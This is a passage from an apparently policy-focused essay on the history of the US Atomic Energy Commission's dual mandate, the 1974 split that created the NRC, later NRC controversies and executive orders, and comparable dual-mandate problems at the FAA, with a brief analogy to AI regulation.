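The AEC's duty to promote nuclear power also affected which hazards it was willing to regulate. In the late 1960s, environmentalists wanted it to stop nuclear plants from discharging warm water that could harm fish. The AEC replied that the 1954 Act covered only radiation, and the courts agreed. But when members of Congress proposed bills to give it authority over these discharges, the AEC opposed them unless coal and oil plants had to meet the same conditions. It feared that nuclear power would otherwise be at a competitive disadvantage, which may have been a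 fair concern for the industry but was an odd reason for a regulator to refuse authority over a hazard.

The regulators were also understaffed. Utilities ordered four reactors in 1965, 20 in 1966 and 31 in 1967. Between 1965 and 1970, the regulatory staff grew by about 50% while their licensing and inspection work grew by about 600%, so the work per employee more than quadrupled. The average construction permit review lengthened from about a year to more than 18 months. One utility executive compared the process to the Spanish Inquisition. The AEC was therefore losing the confidence of the industry as well as the public.

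### Who controlled safety research

The 1961 reorganisation left safety research with the reactor development division. This mattered more as reactors grew. In the late 1960s, manufacturers were designing plants of 800 to 1,000 megawatts because they expected larger plants to produce cheaper electricity, though nobody had run one larger than about 200 megawatts. Between 1963 and 1969 the AEC issued construction permits for 38 reactors bigger than the 515-megawatt Oyster Creek plant in New Jersey, which was still under construction.

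A reactor's fuel keeps producing heat after the reactor shuts down. If a large pipe breaks and the cooling water escapes, the fuel can melt unless an emergency system quickly supplies more water. In small reactors, experts expected the containment building to hold in the radioactivity even if the fuel melted. But as manufacturers built larger reactors, they did not enlarge the containment buildings in proportion. In 1967, an AEC task force acknowledged that melted fuel could break through containment. Public safety now depended heavily on emergency cooling, which engineers had hardly tested.

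The AEC had been planning a test reactor in Idaho, the Loss-of-Fluid Test facility (LOFT), since the early 1960s, but work on it fell years behind. Walker blames weak management and a design change as well as reduced funding, so the AEC's priorities were not the only cause. But the agency did move money from LOFT and other safety research on existing reactors to the breeder. The reactor development division under Milton Shaw managed both programmes, and its main ambition was the breeder. The outside advisers and the AEC's own regulatory staff objected to moving the money, but the regulators did not control the budget.

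Of everything in the AEC's history, this comes closest to the neglect that Holmstrom and Milgrom's model predicts. A working breeder reactor would have been a visible achievement, and Seaborg called it a national priority, whereas a test of emergency cooling could at best confirm what the AEC had already told the public.

### The emergency cooling hearings

In late 1970 and early 1971, researchers in Idaho ran small preliminary tests for LOFT. They heated a model core nine inches long, let the cooling water escape through a break, and injected emergency water. Steam pressure kept the emergency water out of the core, and about 90% of it ran out through the break. The tests showed that the AEC's methods for predicting the course of an accident were unreliable. They could not show that real emergency cooling systems would fail, because a real core was 144 inches long and a real reactor's pipes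 were laid out differently.

Seaborg asked the White House budget office for more money for safety research on ordinary reactors, which he had never done before. Meanwhile, the AEC tried to keep the results from the public and even from the Joint Committee. Walker gives several reasons for this: utilities and the committee were demanding faster licensing, opponents were contesting several plants, and Seaborg was trying to win President Nixon's support for the breeder. All of them concern the growth of nuclear power, so it is hard to treat secrecy and promotion as rival explanations here.

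In June 1971, the AEC issued interim rules for emergency cooling before its task force had finished studying the problem. The rules limited how much heat a reactor could produce and forced some plants to run at lower power, so the AEC was willing to impose costs on the industry. But the Union of Concerned Scientists, a new group of critics, called the rules vague, and scientists in the AEC's own laboratories shared some of the group's doubts.

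The AEC tried to settle the question for all plants at once with public hearings, which began in early 1972. They took 135 days over a year and a half and produced more than 22,000 pages of transcript. Opponents of nuclear power could question the AEC's engineers in public. It emerged that two specialists on the regulatory staff, Morris Rosen and Robert Colmar, had warned in June 1971 that nobody understood the cooling systems well enough to base licences on them. The updated edition of Walker's history, published by the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, gives this disagreement among the AEC's experts as one reason the hearings damaged the agency's credibility.

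The final rule made small but important changes, such as lowering the maximum temperature allowed for the metal around the fuel in an accident from 2,300 to 2,200 degrees Fahrenheit. Later evidence showed that the AEC had been largely right about the equipment, although it had said so before it had the tests to justify its confidence. In LOFT's main tests with nuclear fuel, which finally began in December 1978, the emergency water cooled the core better than the computer models had predicted. In the 1979 accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, the emergency system started as designed, but the operators misread the situation and reduced its flow to a trickle.

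### Reform without a split

The AEC began to change before Congress divided it. In July 1971 a federal appeals court ruled, in a case about the Calvert Cliffs plant in Maryland, that the agency had made "a mockery" of the new law on environmental reviews. James Schlesinger, who became chairman that summer, persuaded the other commissioners not to appeal, although utilities expected long delays. In October he told an industry audience not to expect the AEC to fight the industry's political and commercial battles. He said the agency should be "a referee serving the public interest".

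In 1973 the next chairman, Dixy Lee Ray, took safety research away from Shaw's division and gave it its own division. Shaw resigned. Two new chairmen had corrected some of the AEC's worst habits while the 1954 Act was still in force. But a later chairman could have reversed both changes, and outsiders had little reason to trust them after the AEC had done the opposite for so many years.

Schlesinger's reforms did not restore public confidence. In 1972 the AEC had to abandon a plan to bury radioactive waste in a Kansas salt mine, which it had announced without a thorough study of the geology. Critics increasingly attacked the dual mandate itself, and one compared it to letting a fox guard a henhouse. Distrust of the government over the Vietnam War made things worse. After hearing a radiation expert from a national laboratory debate a critic, one student said, "we can't believe him. He works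 for the government". The same objection would have applied to employees of a separate regulator.

### Why Congress acted in 1974

The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (2014) has explained the split as a safety reform, writing that the United States "led the way in ensuring credible oversight" by separating regulator from promoter. The documents from 1974 give more weight to energy. The Senate Committee on Government Operations' report on the bill, *Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), begins with the need to consolidate the government's scattered energy research, then turns to better regulation of nuclear power. It describes separating the AEC's regulatory work from promotion as an "additional purpose", a response to growing criticism of the conflict between them.

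The committee's account of the bill's development supports the same reading. In early 1971, before the dispute over emergency cooling became public, Nixon proposed a large new department of natural resources. It would have taken over policy and funding for the AEC's research, but the AEC would have kept operating as before, with both jobs. Nixon first proposed a separate nuclear regulator in June 1973. By then he wanted one agency for all energy research, with the AEC's laboratories at its core. The committee attributed the change in his plans to the growing importance of energy research. Once the AEC's research had moved to the new agency, the AEC's licensing staff would have to be placed elsewhere.

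The Arab oil embargo helps to explain why Congress agreed to divide the commission, but not why the division was proposed in June 1973, because the embargo began that October. In November, Nixon asked Congress to consider the research agency and the nuclear regulator separately from his more controversial plans for a new department, so that it could approve the two agencies quickly. He justified the request by saying that the country needed to become self-sufficient in energy.

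President Ford signed the Energy Reorganization Act on October 11, 1974. The day before, his budget office had listed the bill's major purposes in a memorandum. The first was to consolidate energy research, and the second was to separate nuclear promotion from safety, "a reform long sought by many groups" (White House's *Enrolled Bill H.R. 11510*, 1974). The Federal Energy Administration, which managed the country's response to the oil shortage, recommended that Ford sign the bill because the agency supported central management of energy research. In the White House's *Statement by the President on Signing the Energy Reorganization Act of 1974* (1974), Ford called the law a big step towards meeting the nation's energy needs.

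None of this makes the safety argument a pretext. Congress could have created a research agency and left the AEC's regulators inside it, but it probably didn't because critics' complaints had made that arrangement hard to defend. The Senate committee also heard from both the Union of Concerned Scientists and Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer. By 1974 both supporters and opponents of nuclear power wanted separate agencies, but critics wanted a stricter regulator, while Nixon wanted one that would concentrate on licensing and presumably do it faster.

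*Atomic Fission* (Wellock and Boyle, 2025) is the fullest history of the law. Wellock and Boyle are the official historians of the NRC and the Department of Energy, but they write in their own names, not for their agencies. The book continues into the early 1980s, when both agencies survived attempts to dismantle them. Boyle told the Department of Energy (2025) that it highlights "various factors" in the AEC's abolition, which fits the documents of 1974 better than the view that Congress acted on safety alone. Most likely, the safety disputes made the AEC's structure indefensible and the energy crisis gave Congress a reason to replace it.

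### What the Energy Reorganization Act changed

The Act abolished the AEC and divided its work between the Energy Research and Development Administration (ERDA) and the NRC. Both opened on January 19, 1975. ERDA also took over energy research from the Interior Department and other agencies, so the budget office expected it to have more staff than those transferred from the AEC.

| | ERDA | NRC |
|---|---|---|
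| Main work | Energy research, national laboratories, nuclear weapons | Licensing and regulating civilian nuclear power |
| Leadership | One administrator | Five commissioners |
| Staff from the AEC | About 6,320 | About 1,970 |
| Total staff expected in October 1974 | 7,124 | About 1,900 |
| Expected budget, fiscal year 1975 | $4,193 million | About $140 million |

ERDA's budget was about 30 times the NRC's, so the regulator was by far the smaller part of the old agency. The ratio does not measure how much the government preferred promotion to safety, because much of ERDA's money went to weapons and laboratories.

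The most important legal change was to who made the final decision. The AEC's regulatory staff had answered to commissioners who also promoted nuclear power, whereas the NRC's commissioners had no duty to promote it and could not be overruled by anyone in the research agency, ERDA. The Act also gave the NRC its own research office. This corrected the weakness that the LOFT dispute had exposed, although the office still depended on ERDA's laboratories for many of its experiments.

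Much else stayed the same. The NRC began with the AEC's staff and rules, and its first chairman, William Anders, had been an AEC commissioner. The Joint Committee, which had pressed for faster development since the 1950s, continued to oversee nuclear power until Congress abolished it in 1977. The separation of promotion from regulation also applied mainly to commercial reactors. The NRC could license certain ERDA facilities, including demonstration breeders that supplied electricity, but ERDA remained responsible for safety at its own weapons plants and most of its laboratories. The Department of Energy inherited this arrangement when it absorbed ERDA in October 1977.

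### Was the dual mandate to blame?

The AEC made strict safety decisions as well as lax ones. In 1971 it proposed lowering the limits on radioactive releases from plants by a factor of about 100, despite protests from the industry and many radiation experts. Most plants were already far below the old limits, so they had to change less than that figure suggests. Walker concludes that the AEC considered development more immediate than safety, but not more important. This is generous, but it fits the Fermi decision, in which the commissioners wanted the reactor started right away and expected to resolve the safety questions later.

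Other causes contributed. Nobody in 1956 had the data to say whether a large breeder reactor near Detroit would be safe. A separate agency would have lacked the data too, but it might have waited. The rush to large reactors in the 1960s came mainly from competition between General Electric and Westinghouse, which sold early plants at a loss to win customers. But the AEC licensed the large plants before it had tested their emergency cooling.

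The AEC's secrecy probably came partly from its origins in weapons work, where hiding information was normal. A separate civilian regulator might have been more open from the start. But the AEC also had a motive to hide the results of the emergency cooling tests, because publishing them could have slowed licensing and weakened support for the breeder reactor.

Pressure from Congress is the alternative explanation that is hardest to rule out. The Joint Committee wanted reactors quickly, and it would have supervised a separate regulator as well. An independent commission in 1956 would have faced the same pressure with fewer experts and no laboratories. The committee's staff may therefore have been right that it was too early for a split. That objection was much weaker by the late 1960s, when the AEC had several hundred regulatory employees and dozens of large reactors to review.

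The case against the dual mandate is strongest on research money and disclosure. The AEC moved funds from safety tests to the breeder reactor over its regulators' objections, and it withheld findings that could have hurt the industry. Officials with authority over both promotion and regulation made those choices, and the regulators had no independent budget or right to publish that would have helped them resist. The evidence is weaker on technical standards. The emergency cooling systems turned out to work, and no commercial reactor in the United States had a major accident while the AEC existed. If the officials promoting AI also decided which safety tests to fund and which results to publish, an AI ministry could repeat the AEC's mistakes even without approving a dangerous model.

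## The Nuclear Regulatory Commission since 1975

If the AEC's regulators were lenient with the nuclear industry because their agency also promoted it, they should have become stricter at the NRC, which had no promotional duties. Outside investigators first examined whether they had in 1979, after the accident at Three Mile Island, the worst in the history of American commercial nuclear power.

### Three Mile Island

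Early on March 28, 1979, a relief valve at the Three Mile Island plant in Pennsylvania opened as it should and then failed to close. An indicator light showed only that the valve had received the signal to close, so the operators thought it was shut. Cooling water escaped for more than two hours while they held back the emergency system meant to replace it. The accident wrecked the reactor but released very little radiation. The President's Commission on the Accident at Three Mile Island (1979) expected fewer than ten extra cancer deaths among the two million people living within 50 miles, and possibly none. People usually call it the Kemeny Commission, after its chairman, Dartmouth president John Kemeny.

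The NRC had missed a clear warning. In September 1977, operators at Davis-Besse, an Ohio plant with a reactor from the same manufacturer, had also interrupted emergency cooling during a similar incident. The NRC's published account listed the incident as a valve malfunction and left out what the operators did. One of the agency's inspectors raised the issue in 1978, made no progress for about five months, and then went directly to two of the commissioners. They thought his complaint deserved a closer look, but he met them only a week before the accident at Three Mile Island.

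The Kemeny Commission concluded that "some of the old promotional philosophy" still influenced the NRC's work and that the agency had sometimes put the industry's convenience ahead of safety. One sitting commissioner thought the agency was still "fundamentally geared to trying to nurture a growing industry".

In 1975 the NRC considered requiring extra instruments to help operators diagnose an accident, but it delayed the requirement because the industry's trade association objected. The lack of these instruments added to the confusion at Three Mile Island. The NRC's chairman, Joseph Hendrie, told a congressional committee that the agency had not applied stricter emergency-planning rules to existing plants because it had to balance costs against safety. The committee found that the cost would not have been significant.

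The NRC's staff could also label a safety problem "generic" if it affected many plants, and then license each plant without solving it. In 1976 the Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards, the panel of outside experts that had doubted the Fermi reactor 20 years earlier, asked for more analysis of possible accidents before Three Mile Island's second reactor began commercial operation. The staff called this a generic issue, and the NRC licensed the reactor two years later without resolving it.

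Much of what went wrong at Three Mile Island had little to do with promotion, though. Regulators had spent years studying the sudden break of a huge pipe, the subject of the AEC's emergency cooling hearings, and had neglected small leaks and the people in the control room. The rules were so long and complicated that companies came to equate compliance with safety. An agency that disliked nuclear power could have made both mistakes. The NRC was also only four years old, so the findings may be better evidence of how slowly officials change their habits than of how separate agencies work in general. In *TMI Lessons*, even Jack Devanney, a fierce critic of the NRC, calls the Kemeny report factual, though he also calls it a product of "the establishment" that treads lightly on accountability.

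The Kemeny Commission wanted to replace the NRC's five commissioners with a single administrator from outside the agency, who would bring in new people. It did not suggest reuniting regulation with promotion. President Carter kept the five-member commission and in 1980 gave its chairman more authority. A single administrator might have managed the agency better, but a president would probably have found one person easier to control than five.

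### Davis-Besse and the owner's costs

Davis-Besse was in the news again 25 years after its warning. In August 2001 the NRC asked the owners of certain reactors to check by December 31 for cracks in the nozzles, the tubes through which control rods pass into the reactor vessel. If a crack ran all the way round a nozzle, the pressure inside the vessel could shoot the nozzle out and leave a hole in the vessel's lid. FirstEnergy, which owned Davis-Besse, wanted to wait for a refuelling shutdown at the end of March. It told the NRC that stopping early could be costly and cause power shortages in Ohio, according to CBS News' *Feds Let Suspect Nuke Plant Run*.

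The NRC's staff drafted an order to shut the Davis-Besse plant and sent it to the commissioners on November 21. Eight days later, the head of the reactor office agreed to let the plant run until February 16 if FirstEnergy took extra precautions. In March, workers discovered that leaking boric acid had eaten a cavity almost all the way through the reactor's six-inch steel lid. Congress's audit office, the GAO (2004), called the corrosion the most serious safety issue in American commercial nuclear power since Three Mile Island.

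The NRC's inspector general, Hubert Bell, investigated the delay and reported in December 2002 that it was "driven in large part by a desire to lessen the financial impact" on FirstEnergy. This concern had an official basis in the NRC's performance goals, one of which was to reduce unnecessary burdens on the companies it regulated. Bell also found that officials seemed to want absolute proof of a safety problem before they would close a plant, when a lack of reasonable assurance that it was safe should have been enough. Such proof was almost impossible to get here, because nobody could prove that the nozzles had cracked without shutting down the reactor to look.

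All the commissioners rejected most of his report. In *Report on NRC's Regulation of Davis-Besse*, their chairman, Meserve (2003), replied that the agency's experts had unanimously agreed that the cracks posed no significant safety concern over such a short period. When workers inspected the nozzles, the cracks were of the size and type the experts had predicted. The August notice had allowed owners to justify a later date, and the draft order was a precaution in case FirstEnergy failed to do so. The staff had not known about the corrosion. Meserve conceded that they should have recorded their reasons sooner and understood the extra precautions better.

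This is a good defence of the decision about the cracks, but it is less convincing about the value of an early inspection, which can also reveal problems that nobody predicted. Workers found the cavity because they had stopped the reactor to examine it, and the delay kept a badly corroded vessel running for almost seven extra weeks. GAO documented that somebody had already shown the plant's NRC inspector rust and boric acid on the lid during a shutdown in 2000. NIRS, a group that opposes nuclear power, adds that NRC staff spent longer deliberating over the shutdown order than over the decision to shelve it.

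By then the NRC had had no duty to promote nuclear power for almost 27 years, yet the owner's costs still seem to have influenced its decision. But the public learned of the dispute from the agency's own inspector general about a year after the decision, whereas the AEC had withheld its 1965 accident estimates for eight years. The split can't fully account for the faster disclosure, because Congress has also put inspectors general in departments that promote industries.

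### The charge of overcaution

Other critics say that the NRC has been much too strict. Their best argument is that a country that doesn't build a reactor may burn coal instead. Coal pollution kills people, but nobody blames the nuclear regulator for those deaths. Devanney once asked Indonesian officials to weigh the hazards of coal against those of nuclear power. One replied that coal's problems were not a nuclear regulator's concern, and that the regulator's job was to make nuclear power as safe as possible.

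Devanney thinks an agency with this job and the final say over every reactor will guarantee stagnation. Unlike the safety-only body in the earlier numerical example, which counted a tenth of a product's benefit, the regulator he describes counts none of it, so it would refuse any reactor that carried any risk.

He would prefer to let the market find the right balance, with a clear scheme for compensating people harmed by an accident. If a government agency has to do it, he wants one agency to be responsible for both providing the power and deciding how safe it must be. His favourite precedent is France in the 1970s, when the safety regulator was a small part of the industry ministry and the state electricity company more or less set its own standards. He writes that France got most of its electricity from nuclear power this way without harming any member of the public, and created a fully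 independent regulator only in 2006. He also praises Japan's old arrangement, although the Fukushima accident happened under it.

President Trump's administration made a similar charge in 2025. According to his executive order, published in the Federal Register as *Ordering the Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025), the government authorised 133 reactors between 1954 and 1978 that companies later completed, but only two of those the NRC has authorised since then have entered commercial operation. The administration also objected to the NRC charging applicants by the hour, which means that it collects more in fees when a review takes longer.

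### Why companies stopped building

Reactor construction did collapse, but the timing does not closely match the split. The NRC opened in 1975, so its first years belong to the period that the administration praised. In 1979, when the Kemeny Commission complained that the agency cared too much about licensing, 72 reactors were operating and another 92 had construction permits, for a total of 164. Companies completed only 133 of all the reactors authorised up to 1978, so at least 30 of the reactors with permits never ran because their owners gave up on them despite having permission to build.

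Slower growth in demand for electricity is one likely reason reactor orders fell. Demand had doubled about every ten years for decades, and utilities ordered reactors expecting that to continue. After the oil shock of 1973, demand grew less than half as fast. Utilities ordered about 40 reactors in 1973 but only four in 1975, when the NRC had barely started work.

High interest rates made delays more expensive. Banks' main lending rate passed 20% in 1980. A utility that had borrowed $1 billion for a half-finished reactor would pay $50 million in interest for each year of delay at a rate of 5%, but $150 million at 15%. Construction costs were also rising, partly because of the rush to build very large plants in the 1960s.

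Regulation is still part of the explanation. After Three Mile Island, the NRC required changes to reactors already under construction. This caused delays, and high interest rates made each delay more expensive. The regulator's effect therefore can't be calculated by subtracting the effects of demand and interest rates from the total.

The NRC licensed 14 large reactors between 2012 and 2018, which counts against the idea that a safety-only regulator will approve nothing. Companies finished two, at the Vogtle plant in Georgia, years late and at more than twice the expected cost. They abandoned two partly built reactors in South Carolina and never started the other ten, largely because natural gas had become cheap. The NRC's requirements may have contributed to the high costs, but it did not stop these projects by refusing to license them. Factors other than regulation also make the French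 example hard to interpret. France had one state company building many nearly identical reactors, which would have kept costs down under almost any regulator.

The critics are probably right about the incentives of a safety-only regulator, but wrong to treat those incentives as the main cause of the collapse. Many members of Congress nevertheless came to think that the NRC should pay more attention to what the country loses when the agency is slow.

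### How the industry's benefits returned

In 2024 large majorities of both parties passed the ADVANCE Act to speed up the deployment of new reactors. It requires the NRC to regulate "in a manner that is efficient and does not unnecessarily limit" the use of nuclear energy or its benefits to society. The NRC had to rewrite its mission statement to match, and since January 2025 the statement has included enabling the safe use and deployment of nuclear technology.

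This is a limited change because the word "unnecessarily" permits any restriction that safety requires, and the NRC can obey the law without helping a particular company. The requirement resembles the Food and Drug Administration's duty to review new medicines promptly.

Trump went further in Executive Order 14300 of May 2025. He declared that the NRC's mission "shall include facilitating nuclear power while ensuring reactor safety", and told the agency to consider the economic and national security benefits of nuclear power in its licensing decisions. He faulted it for not "efficiently promoting" nuclear energy, a job Congress had taken away from the regulators in 1974. The White House's *President Donald J. Trump Directs Reform of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission* (2025) listed support for the domestic nuclear industry among the order's aims. Trump wants nuclear capacity to grow from about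 100 gigawatts in 2024 to 400 by 2050, and expects it to power AI, among other industries.

An earlier order, printed in the Federal Register (2025) that February, requires independent agencies generally to send significant rules to a White House office for review before publishing them. The president's budget director sets performance standards for agency heads and can adjust the agencies' spending on particular activities to advance the president's priorities. Each agency must also have a White House liaison. The budget provision is almost the opposite of what the IAEA's guide recommends for nuclear regulators.

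Trump justified this order by arguing that regulators have a great deal of power and voters cannot remove them, so an elected president should supervise them. The AI Now Institute's *Reinstate the Nuclear Regulatory Commission's Independence* objects that the two orders expose nuclear safety to political aims. The institute, a research group critical of the AI industry, is particularly worried that the NRC must consult the Defense and Energy departments about radiation limits, because both have reasons to want AI adopted quickly. Its claim that independence used to shield the NRC from political and industry influence is too generous, given what investigators found in 1979 and 2002. But the earlier influence was informal and its exposure could at least embarrass officials, whereas a president can now openly shape the agency's spending and priorities.

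Trump also changed the commission's membership. The 1974 Act allows a president to remove a commissioner for inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance. In June 2025 Trump dismissed Christopher Hanson, a Democrat who had been chairman under President Biden. Hanson protested that he had been dismissed without cause. The White House answered that organisations are more effective when their leaders work towards the same goals. Annie Caputo, a Republican commissioner, resigned the next month. Hanson's dismissal may matter more than the loss of one vote, because it gives the remaining commissioners a personal reason to avoid disagreeing with the president in public.

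The current chairman, Ho Nieh, denies that the agency has lost its autonomy. He argues that regulators must license reactors faster because demand for power is growing rapidly (Acharya, 2026, *'Independence does not mean isolation'*). Both of Trump's orders also state that they leave the agencies' legal powers intact, so the commissioners still make the final decision on each licence.

### Deadlines, advisers and radiation limits

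Under Executive Order 14300, the NRC must decide within 18 months whether a company may build and operate a new reactor, and within a year whether an existing one may keep running. It can pause these deadlines only if the applicant causes the delay. A cap on the hourly fees the NRC can collect enforces the deadlines, so the agency doesn't gain financially from taking longer.

If NRC officials still have doubts at the 18-month deadline, they must either refuse a project that the president wants or approve it with questions unresolved, as the AEC did with the Fermi reactor in 1956.

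Supporters of the policy are pleased with the early results. On November 9, 2026, the NRC issued a construction permit for four reactors at a Dow chemical site in Texas, the third advanced reactor project it had cleared that year. August (2026), in *Reactor Permits Pile Up Under Trump as Democrats Prepare to Take Over*, reported that the staff finished the safety review a month early, which an NRC spokeswoman credited to a small core team and close work with the applicant. The speed may simply reflect better management rather than less care. Even with the permit, Dow has not committed to building the reactors, and the companies still need a separate licence to operate them.

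In October the NRC adopted a rule that lets companies use the results of Energy and Defense Department reactor demonstrations in their applications. Supporters, including the Heritage Foundation and two reactor companies, told the agency that the usual process was slow and expensive. The Union of Concerned Scientists and state energy agencies in Oregon and New York were sceptical. Wilkinson (2026) reports in *NRC finalizes rule allowing commercial reactor license applicants to reuse DOE, DOD* that opponents feared some of the data might be classified and the departments might accept risks a civilian regulator would not.

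The NRC replied that it would still review every application independently, and added a passage confirming that its safety standards had not changed. The final rule requires a company to show how the earlier approval meets the agency's requirements and to account for any differences in the design or site. The rule is more cautious than Order 14300, in which Trump told the NRC not to revisit risks that the departments had already addressed. But it still gives the Energy Department, which promotes nuclear power, a larger part in showing that commercial reactors are safe.

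The agency is also narrowing the work of its outside advisers. In March 2026, the NRC's *Wholesale Revision of Regulations Under Executive Order 14300* listed a planned rule called "Rescission of Advisory Committee on Reactor Safeguards Functions". The version the agency announced in November sounds milder and focuses the committee's reviews on new designs and significant safety issues. According to Newsroom America's *NRC Streamlines Advisory Committee Role to Speed Advanced Nuclear Licensing* (2026), both Nieh and the committee's chairman supported it. The change has some merit, because the Kemeny Commission found that the committee's part-time members had too few staff to follow up their concerns. However, the commission also found that no other body independent of the NRC's staff regularly reviewed safety questions. If the committee reviews only new or significant issues, it must rely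 on someone else to identify them.

Radiation limits are the most technical part of the dispute. The NRC has long assumed that any dose of radiation carries a risk proportional to its size, so it has required companies to keep doses "as low as reasonably achievable", even below the legal limit. In his order, Trump called the assumption scientifically unsound and told the agency to reconsider it. In July 2026 the NRC proposed replacing the requirement with fixed thresholds. The proposal would also let companies average some workers' doses over several years and apply for higher limits on public exposure in certain circumstances.

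Senator Patty Murray and Representative Marcy Kaptur, senior Democrats on the committees that fund the NRC, questioned the plan in a letter released by the Senate Appropriations Committee (2026). They said they supported efficient regulation but asked for the scientific basis for the new limits and an analysis of the effects on workers' health. They also worried about the combined effect of making 27 sets of rule changes at once, and asked what results would persuade the NRC to restore a requirement it had dropped. The last question is a good one because serious accidents are so rare that several years without one would not prove the new rules safe.

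The NRC is attempting all this with fewer people. GAO's *Nuclear Power*, published in September 2026, found that the agency had a net loss of about 500 employees in two years. Most of those who left had retired voluntarily. The ADVANCE Act had given the NRC new powers to hire quickly and pay more, but by July the agency had used only the power to award bonuses, which it gave to 18 people. Commissioner Bradley Crowell told senators in May that the agency was losing its most experienced staff and would replace them with "interns and fellows". The staff losses make the deadlines more worrying, because inexperienced reviewers need more time to find a flaw.

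### A split undone without a merger

It is too early to know whether these changes have made American reactors less safe. They have brought promotion back into the regulator's work without recreating the AEC. The NRC and the Energy Department still have different heads and budgets, so the structural separation of 1974 survives. At the next review meeting of the nuclear safety convention, other governments could fairly ask the United States whether that separation is still effective in the convention's sense.

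The split changed who has to answer for a safety decision, and that change has lasted. When the NRC let Davis-Besse keep running, its commissioners had no reactor programme of their own to protect and had to defend the choice as a safety judgement. But a separate agency still depends on politicians for its members, money and mission, and a president who wants more reactors can use all three to put pressure on it.

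A later president could revoke both orders in a day. Only Congress could change the ADVANCE Act, and replacing experienced engineers would take years. From January 2027, Democrats will control the committees that oversee the NRC, and Murray and Kaptur's letter suggests that Democrats will ask harder questions about safety. They may not want to slow licensing much, since many of them voted for the ADVANCE Act.

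## Aviation, offshore drilling and Japanese nuclear power

Congress divided the AEC before any American commercial reactor had a major accident. In aviation, offshore drilling and Japanese nuclear power, governments acted only after a disaster, and they chose a different remedy in each case. In 1996 Congress reworded the legal mandate of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) but kept the agency intact. In 2010 the US Interior Department began dividing its offshore drilling agency into three. In 2012 Japan took its nuclear regulator out of the ministry that promoted nuclear power.

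### Cheap flights and too few inspectors

The Federal Aviation Act of 1958 gave the FAA a dual mandate. The agency had to regulate air commerce so as to promote both its development and its safety, and it also had to promote, encourage and develop civil aviation, according to Lunken, in *What Prompted Congress to Change the FAA’s Original ‘Dual Mandate’?*

By the 1990s the FAA's parent, the Transportation Department, was keen on new low-fare airlines. In April 1996 the transportation secretary, Federico Peña, announced that the department had certified 39 new jet airlines since early 1993 and that one passenger in seven was flying because of low fares. The Christian Science Monitor's *A Call for FAA to Change, From Ground Up* quoted him as saying that an office in the department helped applicants through certification. The FAA's head, David Hinson, had once run a low-fare start-up. But the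 agency had only 2,500 inspectors for all the country's airlines. They were overworked and could not keep up with the growth, and nobody could count the faults they missed.

On May 11, 1996, a plane flown by ValuJet, one of the new airlines, caught fire after leaving Miami and crashed in the Everglades, killing all 110 people on board. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) investigates accidents independently of the FAA but cannot make rules. Its *Safety Recommendation* (1997) reports that a maintenance contractor had loaded five boxes of old chemical oxygen generators into a cargo hold without packing or labelling them properly, and that at least one went off and started the fire. The hold had no smoke detector or extinguisher because its designers expected a fire to use up the air and go out, but the generators supplied this one with oxygen.

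The NTSB blamed the contractor, the airline and the FAA. After a similar cargo fire in 1988, it had advised the FAA to require fire detectors and extinguishers in all such holds. The FAA finally refused in August 1993, saying the equipment was not worth its cost. The NTSB concluded that the ValuJet plane would probably not have crashed if the FAA had taken the advice. The NTSB was what Biber calls an "agency as lobbyist", and for eight years the FAA faced few political consequences for ignoring it.

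The refusal saved airlines money, but it is weak evidence against the dual mandate. Presidents have required American safety agencies to weigh the costs of major rules since the 1980s, so an FAA with no duty to promote flying might have refused too. The FAA's supervision of ValuJet is stronger evidence. Two of its inspection reports, in February and early May, indicated that the airline had problems and should have to be certified again. After the crash, both Peña and Hinson insisted that ValuJet was safe. The FAA grounded it five weeks later for "serious deficiencies" in maintenance, according to Government Executive's *ValuJet Crash Claims More Victims* (1996).

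### New wording for the same agency

The day after the grounding, Peña asked Congress to give the FAA "a single primary mission: safety". In October 1996 Congress passed a provision titled "Elimination of dual mandate", but it removed only part of that mandate.

The new law put safety and security first in the list of goals for air commerce. It also deleted a reference to the industry's "development" and struck the word "promoting" from another goal, but it left "encouraging" in the same sentence and added "new aviation technology" to the things to encourage. The House had wanted to remove the promotional language from a separate section on the FAA's duties. The final law followed the Senate in keeping the duty to encourage the development of civil aviation and adding a duty to encourage safety, and it left "Promotion" as the first word of the section's heading.

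The members of Congress who negotiated the text said they wanted to address public perceptions that promotion might conflict with safety, and did not intend to require "any changes in the FAA's current organization or functions". Some supporters described the change more ambitiously. One senator complained in the Congressional Record that under the old law the FAA had to promote air commerce "but keep an eye on safety as well", and he or she presented the new law as ending that dilemma.

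The IAEA recognises in its guide that perceptions are a legitimate concern, but it expects a government to earn public trust by making the regulator independent. Congress tried to win that trust without moving any officials. Analysts told The Christian Science Monitor at the time that a change on paper would not be enough and that the FAA's culture would also have to change.

In November 1996, a month after the law passed, the FAA announced that it would require fire detectors and extinguishers in the cargo holds of about 2,800 older aircraft. The NTSB attributed the decision to the crash. That seems right, since the FAA could have issued the same rule under the old wording.

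American airlines later became very safe, with no major fatal crash between February 2009 and January 2025, even though the FAA kept its old structure and still ran air traffic control as well as regulating airlines. The agency's relationship with Boeing, the country's only maker of large airliners, was less successful.

### The Boeing 737 MAX

In October 2018 a nearly new Boeing 737 MAX crashed off Indonesia, and in March 2019 another crashed in Ethiopia, killing 346 people in total. On both flights, a false reading from a sensor on the outside of the plane set off MCAS, new software that could push the nose down without a command from the pilots. The plane had two of these sensors, but the software relied on only one. On the Indonesian flight, it forced the nose down more than 20 times while the pilots tried to raise it.

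The House Transportation Committee's *The Design, Development & Certification of the Boeing 737 MAX* (2020), which the committee's Democratic staff wrote after an 18-month investigation, blamed Boeing's engineering and management. It also found that the FAA's oversight was "grossly insufficient" and attributed this to regulatory capture.

Boeing did much of the FAA's checking itself. American law lets the FAA delegate certification work to private engineers, and the agency had done so for decades. A large unit of Boeing employees judged whether the company's designs met the FAA's requirements. They acted for the FAA, but Boeing paid them and decided their promotions.

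The committee found that the arrangement had failed at a critical point. In 2012 a Boeing test pilot in a simulator took more than ten seconds to respond when MCAS activated by mistake, and described the result as "catastrophic". Federal guidance assumed that pilots would respond within four seconds. Four of the Boeing employees who acted for the FAA knew about the test, but none reported it to the agency. In a 2016 Boeing survey of such employees, 39% of respondents said they had perceived undue pressure.

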